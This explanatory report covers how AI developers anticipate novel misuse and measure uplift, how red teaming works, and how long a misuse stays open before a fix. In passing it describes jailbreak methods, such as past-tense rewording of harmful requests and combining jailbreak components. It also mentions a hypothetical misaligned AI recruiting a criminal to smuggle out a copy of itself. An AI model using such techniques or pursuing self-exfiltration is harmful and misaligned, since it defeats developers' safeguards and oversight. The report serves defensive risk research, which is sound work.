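# Anticipating new kinds of AI misuse and shortening the time from warning to fix

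## What counts as novel misuse, and the steps from first warning to fix

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Known cases include fraud, spam, hacking, covert propaganda and the surveillance of dissidents. AI developers list the misuses they expect and prepare defences against them. A misuse is novel if its goal, method or scale is not on the developer's list. Nobody has prepared for it, so it does damage until someone notices and acts. People who work on the problem try to foresee more of these misuses and to shorten the time between the first sign of an unforeseen one and a working fix.

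*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is an early statement of the problem. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and looked about five years ahead. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. Brundage and colleagues urged AI developers to borrow from computer security, a field with long experience of adversaries. They recommended red teaming outright. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system do harm, so that its weaknesses are found before attackers find them. They left for further research whether forecasts of AI capabilities could give defenders time to prepare, and whether AI needed its own procedures for reporting vulnerabilities in confidence. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), written by three of the co-authors, listed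 red teaming, forecasting and confidential reporting together as practices the field should consider. Brundage and colleagues also sketched scenarios, from tailored phishing emails to a bomb inside a cleaning robot, and warned that "other malicious uses will undoubtedly be invented that we do not currently foresee."

### Misuse, mistakes and misaligned models

AI systems also cause harm that nobody intends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, sorts harms largely by who has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong. A mistake involves no adversary, as when a system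 running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks more coarsely into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

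Misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Banning an account stops a fraudster, at least for a while, but does nothing about a model that goes wrong by itself. Better alignment may make misuse worse, since a system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a fraudster too. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse once AI systems become generally intelligent.

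Some cases are borderline. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related abuse, describes a more ordinary case in which an inexperienced user experiments with a coding tool and ends up with a working attack program that can spread from machine to machine. Without intent, this is a near miss rather than misuse. A near miss is an event in which harm was possible but did not occur, unlike an incident, in which an AI system caused or contributed to actual harm. Guru and colleagues want their scoring system to flag such cases anyway, which seems right because the next user may do the same thing on purpose.

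### Three kinds of novelty

A misuse can be new because of its goal. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI designed its early defences for the language model GPT-3 largely around political disinformation. The company then found people using the model to produce spam for dubious medical products, which had featured less in its risk assessments.

Misuse can be novel because the method is new, even when the goal is familiar. Spam was already a well-known problem when Anthropic prepared to release a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Tests before the launch showed that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Because the finding came early, the company had time to build new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

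The remaining kind of novelty is an old method used at a new scale or by less skilled people. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that automated phishing might let attackers target people whose language they don't speak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who ran the same con as before but used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously non-native than traditional ones.

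The change in such cases is in uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with the AI system than with the other tools available. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, breaks uplift down into speed, scale and depth. It reports that a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several unconnected criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. It picked these cases because they were the most notable it had found, so they provide evidence of what one person can now do but little evidence of how often it happens.

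Much of the misuse that providers catch seems to rely on old methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes actors who added AI to their existing methods instead of developing new ones. This pattern may partly reflect where the company looked, because familiar crimes are easier to recognise.

Novelty also depends on how specific the developer's list is. If the list includes "fraud", it nominally covers a chatbot that runs romance scams, even though nobody may have built anything to detect one. To judge a company's foresight, a reader therefore needs to know what each entry led the company to test or watch for.

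### Why no list is complete

A useful entry is a threat model, a written account of who might cause which harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. It describes each threat actor, meaning a person or group that attempts misuse, by its aims, skills and resources. A developer could hope to write every threat model that matters for a machine with one function, but not for general-purpose AI.

One reason is how widely AI is used. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems every week, and note that a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Many uses are legitimate or harmful depending on who is asking. A program that searches software for vulnerabilities can help both a defender who wants to repair them and an attacker who wants to break in. The best systems also improve markedly from month to month, so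 a list written for one release may be out of date by the next. Even for a harm already on the list, testers cannot try every wording. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simply putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training.

In a more troubling example, Guru and colleagues matched the activity of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that security teams share. All 13,873 observed actions fitted an existing category. Yet the actor with the highest possible risk score, a spying group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. The group stood out because it had built software around the model that let the AI chain reconnaissance, break-in and theft together and make decisions along the way. The catalogue covered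 the individual actions but had no entry for this kind of AI-run coordination.

### The cycle and the people in it

Developers have to keep revisiting the list because it will always have gaps. Bengio and colleagues describe risk management as a repeating process of identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. For misuse, this process has nine steps.

The developer first lists possible misuses and ranks them by likelihood and by the harm they would do. Testers then look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A jailbreak is universal if it works for nearly all harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. Testers may also estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a specified harmful output in a single attempt. After release, the developer monitors real use for anything the tests missed.

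A suspicious pattern then goes to triage, where staff decide whether it is real, how serious it is and who must act. The fix is a new or altered safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse, such as training the model to refuse, banning an account or adding a classifier. A classifier is a model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless, and its labels determine what the system blocks or sends for review. Someone has to verify the fix by attacking the system again. The developer reports the finding to those who need it and adds it to the list.

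"Reporting" covers several activities that are easy to confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of warnings, incident reporting is formally notifying an authority of an event, and incident response is containing the event and repairing the damage.

| Step | Inside a large AI company | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| List | Policy staff and threat analysts | Specialists in subjects such as terrorism or child safety |
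| Rank | Policy and risk staff | Forecasters, academic risk researchers |
| Test | Red teams, evaluation staff | Government institutes, independent evaluators |
| Watch | Engineers who run classifiers, analysts who compare accounts | Security companies, other AI providers |
| Triage | Investigators, enforcement staff | Partners who can supply evidence |
| Fix | Enforcement staff, engineers, model trainers | Businesses that build products on the model |
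| Verify | A red team that did not build the fix | Hired testers, bug-bounty hunters |
| Report | Threat analysts | Governments and security firms that pass warnings on |
| Update the list | Policy staff | Maintainers of shared catalogues such as ATT&CK |

Job titles differ between companies. At Anthropic, one Safeguards team does most of the internal work, combining policy, enforcement, data science, engineering and threat intelligence. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofit METR among its outside testers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also describes a task missing from the table. Investigators identify who was behind the activity when the evidence allows. This can change the response, because a company may need different partners to deal with a government agency than with a lone spammer.

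Outsiders play the smallest part in triage because the provider holds the records needed to tell whether a pattern is real. An outside researcher who suspects misuse can do little more than report what is visible from the victim's side. Outsiders matter most in verification, since people who built a defence tend to overlook its weaknesses. For this reason, Shah and colleagues want the testers kept separate from the builders. They would also give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the greater effort a determined attacker might put in.

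### Three delays and the exposure window

Three delays separate the first misuse from the working fix. Time to detect runs from the first misuse until someone notices. Time to triage runs from the notice to a decision, and time to fix from the decision to a working safeguard. Their sum is the exposure window, the whole period in which the misuse works:

exposure window = time to detect + time to triage + time to fix

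Suppose a new scam goes unnoticed for 20 days, waits 3 days for a decision and takes 4 days to block. The window is 27 days. Halving the time to block it would save 2 days, while halving the time to detect it would save 10. The harm may also vary from day to day. If word of a jailbreak spreads from forum to forum, the last week does more harm than the first, which makes a quick fix more valuable than if the harm were constant.

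Triage is the easiest delay to overlook. It can take a long time when a misuse is novel, because staff must first decide whether the activity breaks any rule. OpenAI admits that it took longer to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole a key that gives software access to an AI model. One of them used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In the same cluster of operations, an intruder went from a stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so even a one-day window between warning and fix is long.

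The time from warning to fix ends only when the fix holds. The Russian-speaking spy in the report used AI agents to check whether security products detected the operation's malware, and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Those products were other companies' defences, but an AI provider that blocks one wording of a request can expect similarly persistent attempts to get around the block.

### What a provider can see and repair

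How much of this a provider can do depends on how people reach the model. In a chat application, the provider runs the model on its own servers, so it handles every prompt and answer and has the user's account details. With a programming interface (API), a customer's software sends the requests. The provider still handles all the text, but the person behind a request may be one of the customer's own users, about whom the provider knows nothing. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, writes and runs programs on the user's machine while the model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can see the instructions and whatever results return to the model.

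Guru and colleagues found that 80% of their banned accounts had misused Claude Code, and that people who used only one access route posed about the same risk whichever route they used. A provider that monitored only its chat application would have missed much of this misuse.

On all three routes, a provider can suspend an account, and it can change a classifier or the model for everyone at once. Brundage and colleagues saw this advantage in 2018, when they discussed "central access" as an alternative to publishing AI systems in full. But the provider has only a partial view of misuse. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the account belongs to a victim. Some threat actors also use different companies' models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports, so each company may see a fragment that looks harmless.

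Misuse of downloadable models is harder to detect and fix. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone can run a copy on a private computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. Users can remove the safeguards with further training, and nobody can recall the copies. Websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, which according to Bengio and colleagues hinders casual offenders, but a determined actor can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it, so the exposure window for a misuse that works on released weights may never close.

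Most of the defence therefore has to come before release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. They estimated in February 2026 that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. So a misuse that a provider blocks on its own servers today may become possible within months on models that nobody can monitor or patch.

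## Listing possible misuses and ranking them by likelihood

Testers turn a list entry such as "fraud" into a threat model by choosing a threat actor, listing the steps that actor must complete, and marking the step where most such actors fail. They then ask whether the AI system helps them past that step. If it only helps with steps that are already easy, the entry can go near the bottom of the list.

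### Finding the step that stops most attackers

Suppose a small gang wants to run investment scams in a language its members speak badly. It must obtain people's contact details, win a victim's trust over weeks of messages, persuade the victim to pay, and move the money before a bank freezes it. If the chances of success at these steps were 90%, 10%, 80% and 50% (invented numbers), multiplying them would give each attempt a 3.6% chance of success. An AI tool that guaranteed the gang contact details would raise this only to 4%, while a chatbot that doubled the chance of winning trust would raise it to 7.2%. Testers should therefore spend their time on the long conversations used to win trust.

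The arithmetic is rough because it assumes that success at one step does not change the odds at the next, and it leaves out repeated attempts, which AI makes easy. The hardest step can also change. If chatbots raised the chance of winning trust to 90%, moving the money would become the hardest step, and a bank might be better placed than the AI company to stop the scam.

For hacking, testers can take the steps of an attack from existing frameworks. The defence company Lockheed Martin publishes a "Cyber Kill Chain" that divides an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's goal, and defenders try to interrupt at least one of them. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that such frameworks, including the ATT&CK catalogue, record what attackers have already done. For a misuse that nobody has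 tried, developers have to start by asking what the attackers know, own and can afford.

### Describing the attacker

Zhang's master's thesis at Tsinghua University compares how AI developers describe the people who might misuse a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers the twelve developers that had published policies for managing severe risks as of April 2026. The thesis deals mainly with downloadable models, whose developers have to describe these people accurately before release.

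The coding company Magic gave one of the fullest descriptions of a malicious actor, who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor in either field. Two companies can therefore report the same test result with different attackers in mind. Zhang adds that major developers of downloadable models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no descriptions of attackers.

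Zhang's remedy is to describe every actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts in ordinary interfaces | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None that is relevant | Mastery and original ideas |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster doing everything | An institution that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
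| Equipment and facilities | What anyone can get | Large facilities in continuous use |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Some of the tiers are based on records of real attacks. For the money tiers, Zhang mainly used an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. The time tiers combine the planning periods of 272 terrorism cases with data on how long hackers stay in a network before someone notices them, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that these two sources measure different phases of an attack. Evidence is scarcest for the richest actors, whose operations are rare and hard to reconstruct.

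Two profiles show how the description of an actor can change the test. One describes a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with less than $1,000 and several months to spare. This person already has the knowledge that a quiz-style benchmark measures, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and using trained biologists as the participants. The other describes a criminal group of five hackers who have money and technical skill but know little about their targets. Tests for this group should measure whether the model speeds up research on victims and lowers the expertise an attack requires. A tester who called both actors "moderately capable" would probably use the same test for both and learn little about either.

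The same profiles suggest that assessors may struggle to apply the tiers consistently. Zhang puts the graduate in the second technical tier, though having little experience with AI beyond consumer interfaces fits the lowest. Zhang puts the criminals in the "advanced" tier for skill, though their technical fluency is "intermediate", and in the infrastructure tier for people who control their own, though they rent theirs. If two laboratories differed by a tier in this way, their results would be almost as hard to compare as before. The taxonomy also leaves out motive, but a ranking needs an estimate of how many people would attempt a misuse as well as what they could do.

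### Widening the list

Profiles can help testers add misuses to a list as well as refine the ones already there. A tester can change one attribute while holding the others fixed, for instance by giving the lone graduate two years instead of a few months, and ask whether a new misuse becomes possible. Zhang argues that this reveals cases people miss when they imagine an attacker as a type. But the six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, so someone must still decide which are realistic.

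*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests five other ways for developers to find possible misuses: asking specialists in different fields, studying past misuse of related technologies, breaking broad risk taxonomies down into specific applications, considering what worries policymakers, and searching high-risk systems for weak points. These methods probably miss different things. Specialists know their own field best, past incidents tend to suggest similar ones, and policymakers' worries partly follow the news. A taxonomy can be very broad (MIT's AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,700 risks), but someone has to specify an actor and a series of steps for each category.

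One of Goldstein and Sastry's examples is an AI agent that uses a synthetic voice and a radio to intrude on air traffic channels and cause crashes. An aviation expert may not know what voice synthesis can do, and an AI tester may never think of radio. If nobody thinks of this misuse, nobody will test for it, and every later stage of the assessment will miss it too. A company therefore has reason to combine several sources and to put people from different fields on the same panel. Goldstein and Sastry do not compare how many misuses each source turns up, so a company can't tell from their list where an extra week of work would help most.

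Goldstein and Sastry describe the Delphi method, which could make expert panels more systematic. Experts give separate answers, see one another's reasons, and revise. Goldstein and Sastry suggest using it to forecast what future systems will make possible, but a company could also use it to collect possible misuses. Language models could add to the list with little effort. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues in which one AI system identified social groups that another discussed in offensive ways. That experiment tested whether a model could find bad answers, which is a narrower task than thinking of a misuse that hasn't happened yet.

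### Plausibility, performance and observed use

The longer a list of possible misuses is, the more a developer needs to rank them. Goldstein and Sastry estimate how likely a misuse is in three stages: whether a system can do the harmful task, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way. Their framework does not cover severity, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer therefore has to combine their estimate of likelihood with a separate estimate of the harm.

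Showing that a misuse is **plausible** takes only one success. Testers usually look for one by red teaming, which they can do quickly and before release. They don't have to complete the harmful task itself. For example, a model that can invent new harmless chemicals may well be able to invent harmful ones.

Unlike a success, a model's failure at a task proves little, because a better prompt, an extra tool or a second attempt might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and cite a paper in which adding "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance. To allow for this, they suggest a safety margin, under which testers count a misuse as plausible if the model comes close enough to doing the task that further training could make up the difference. The choice of tester also matters, because a company's employees may lack expertise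 in the field, share one another's assumptions, or feel pressure to play down a risk before a launch.

Performance covers quality, reliability, cost and ease of use. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, are cheap to run and easy to repeat. But a model may have seen the answers during training, and a good score doesn't guarantee success in practice.

Experiments come closer to real conditions. In a study that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators replied to the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. Someone who wanted to fake a wave of public opinion could therefore expect legislators to respond. Many other misuses are too dangerous to try on the public, and researchers can't ethically give a new model to a real propaganda agency to see how it would use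 it. They have to use volunteers instead, and real attackers may be more skilled or determined.

An AI tool's performance matters less if attackers already have other tools that work as well. In 2023, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and journalists, but it did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it could not measure uplift. Goldstein and Sastry report that follow-up studies with a comparison gave "a messier picture". Price also matters. Few criminals will switch to an expensive, unreliable AI tool if it writes malware no better than what they already have.

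**Observed use** is the only direct evidence of what attackers choose to do. Goldstein and Sastry ask who is misusing the system, for what exactly, and how often. For example, developers may prepare for terrorists seeking help with a chemical weapon, then find them using the model to plan the timing and logistics of an ordinary attack. US officials made a similar error in the 1980s, when they worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

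Evidence of actual misuse comes from providers' monitoring, journalists, incident databases and company threat reports, all of which miss undetected cases. If those cases differ from the known ones, collecting more known cases can make the overall picture less accurate. Past misuse is also a poor guide to how a new model will be misused, because criminals who ignored an earlier version may find the next one worth the trouble. When tests show that a model can support a misuse but nobody has seen it happen, a developer can't easily tell whether criminals aren't interested or investigators haven't found it.

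### Measuring uplift in a real laboratory

In biology, two measures of performance can be far apart. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so blocking by them can't explain the result. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool. Participants had no protocols to follow and weren't told which materials to pick.

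Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The result is imprecise because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can't rule out that the models helped novices, though a very large effect looks unlikely.

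Partial progress suggests that AI helped modestly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, though the next trial could test it.

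More than half of the trial's internet-only group managed to grow cells, a step specialists had expected to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. The later tasks proved much harder than expected, so a company that had marked cell growing as the main obstacle would have tested its model on the wrong step. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

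AI made a much larger difference in work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. (The lead author is not the Zhang of the taxonomy.) Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the participants were not using their full capability. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

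The two studies are compatible, since knowing the answer to a laboratory problem doesn't give someone the skill to do the work. The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a beginner could do without a teacher. The computer study may be more informative about a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge, although its participants were novices too. A developer that relied on benchmarks alone would probably overestimate the danger from beginners, while relying on the laboratory trial alone could lead it to underestimate the danger from trained people.

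Even for beginners, the laboratory trial only partly resembles a real attack. Hong and colleagues made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to find, and by letting participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and might learn to use the models better. Participants had just four hours of training with AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

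Trials of this kind are also slow and expensive. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, during which AI companies launched four new frontier models. The METR article proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the results of quicker tests correctly. This schedule would suit models that run on a company's own servers, but not models whose weights the company has already published.

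The models in the trial are now well behind the best ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The 2025 trial can't refute either judgement, because both concern newer models and the second also concerns people unlike the trial's volunteers. It does provide a baseline. If novices in a repeat trial succeeded 25% of the time with newer models and still about 6% of the time without them, that would be strong evidence that models had become more helpful to novices.

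### How good are expert forecasts?

Most misuses on a list will never be tested in a trial, so developers and governments ask experts to estimate how likely they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

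Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's model o3 had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also gained a second capability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the laboratory trial's results before they came out.

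| | Core tasks completed, internet only | Core tasks completed, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest off. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, though the groups were too small to show much about who forecasts best. In one survey, the typical forecaster expected AI to take much longer to answer hard virology questions than it did. In the other, the typical forecaster greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, a company can't correct for them by moving every expert estimate up or down.

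Experts' "if–then" estimates deserve caution too. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, o3 had met the condition that experts had predicted would raise the risk to 1.5%. Yet the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels were different, and the second question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, so this is not a clean test. Still, it suggests that a capability may seem more decisive when people imagine it than after it arrives.

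Learning the trial's results changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% when told to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in an actual repeat with 2026 models.

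Such a repeat could show within months whether the last forecast was right. An estimated 0.3% risk of an epidemic is much harder to check, because the most likely outcome is no epidemic whether the true risk is 0.1% or 1%. Companies that rely on expert panels would benefit from asking for predictions about tests, trials and dates alongside the final probability, and from recording who was right.

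### A worked example: fraud

Once it has estimates, a team can combine them in a simple product. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 200 criminal groups could use a certain method of fraud, 10% of them adopt it in a given year, and 30% of those succeed:

200 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 6 successful operations a year

If AI doubles the success rate to 60%, the estimate rises to 12 frauds a year, six more than without AI. Each input is a guess, though, so the next table shows how the estimate of 12 changes when one input varies across a reasonable range and the others stay fixed.

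| Input | Central guess | Range | Operations a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to use the method | 200 | 100 to 400 | 6 to 24 |
| Share that adopt it | 10% | 1% to 30% | 1.2 to 36 |
| Success rate without AI | 30% | 15% to 45% | 6 to 18 |
| Effect of AI on success | 2 times | 1 to 3 times | 6 to 18 |

Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the answer, so an input's importance depends on how uncertain it is in proportion to its size. The adoption rate could vary by a factor of 30, while none of the others varies by more than a factor of four. If the inputs vary independently and the ranges are equally cautious, adoption accounts for nearly three quarters of the uncertainty in the answer, measured on a logarithmic scale. The formula gives 0.15 operations a year, or about one every seven years, with every input at its lowest value, and 120 a year with every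 input at its highest and success capped at 100%.

Adoption and the success rate are probably not independent. A tool that doubles the success rate also makes the method more attractive, so adoption may rise too. If adoption rose from 10% to 30%, AI would have increased the number of operations from 6 to 36, and a team that considered only the success rate would have predicted 12. Some developers use more elaborate quantitative uplift models in misuse safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low, but these models need the same kinds of inputs.

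The fraud should therefore not rank above another misuse merely because its central estimate is 12 and the other's is 10. The amount stolen per operation could easily reverse their order. A team should rank both by their ranges and by the harm each operation does, then spend its research time on adoption. However, tests before release reveal less about adoption than about the other inputs. Red teaming can establish that the method works, and an experiment with volunteers can estimate how much AI improves it. A team can learn how many criminals use the method only after release, and only if someone is monitoring for it.

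## Red teaming for misuse that nobody has listed

Most red teams start with requests that everyone agrees are harmful, such as questions about making a nerve agent, and try to get them past the model's safeguards. This can reveal a weak safeguard, but it doesn't add to the developer's list of possible misuses. Red teaming can also find unlisted misuses, like Goldstein and Sastry's example of an intruder on air traffic radio, but testers then have to invent the harm as well as the wording of the request.

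A company that confuses testing its safeguards with looking for unlisted misuse may take strong safeguards as evidence that its list is complete. Which of the two an exercise can do depends on whom the company recruits, what access it gives them, whether it sets them a target, how it grades and pays for their work, and when it ends the exercise.

### Whom to recruit

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which researchers hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and left the rest largely to their imagination. The workers produced 38,961 attacks.

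The crowd in Ganguli and colleagues' study produced a wide variety of attacks. Some were obvious, such as getting the model to insult people, but there were also small clusters about animal abuse and subtle misinformation, and 916 attempts to extract personal information. Yet the researchers saw no requests for harmful code, although the models were trained partly on Python programs. Anthropic staff, testing informally, also found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowd's data. About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, so most of the data came from fewer people than the crowd's size suggests.

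Experts can explore their subject in more depth and judge whether an answer would work. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure their recruits knew enough to assess instructions for building a bomb or a recipe for methamphetamine. But a chemist is unlikely to think of a new romance scam, so a company that recruits only weapons experts will mostly find weapons problems.

Automated attackers are programs, usually built on language models, that write attacks and try them on the target. They now account for most of the published work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. Automation makes it easier to repeat a test on every new model, and it produces samples large enough to forecast rare failures statistically. However, automated attackers search only the areas that people direct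 them to.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much human experience adds to red teaming. It started with 67 known components of jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. Against SpaceXAI's model Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal in at least one field of harm, compared with 77% of the expert's. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. Across the two vulnerable models and five fields of harm, the two methods' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Both methods used the same 360 harmful requests, so neither could have found a new harm.

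### What access to give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When companies grant more access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the testers publish. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no answer, and left those models out. Without legal protection, other outsiders may make the same choice.

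Each kind of access suits a different search.

| Access | Good for finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary attacker would run into | Anything that takes longer to find than the account survives |
| Unlimited use of the guarded model | Jailbreaks that need thousands of attempts | Whether monitoring would have caught the attacker |
| The model without safeguards | Harms it could help with if every safeguard failed | Whether the safeguards work |
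| The model with tools, documents and staff interviews | Weaknesses in the surrounding software and procedures | Ideas from people outside the small group a company trusts this far |

For unlisted misuse, access to tools may matter more than the number of attempts. FAR.AI's tests sent messages straight to each model, without software that lets it act over many steps, so they couldn't reveal misuse that depends on such software, like the spying group's AI-run coordination. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar criticism of the whole field in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models. They want teams with mixed skills to examine how models, users and their surroundings interact.

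### A fixed target or an open goal

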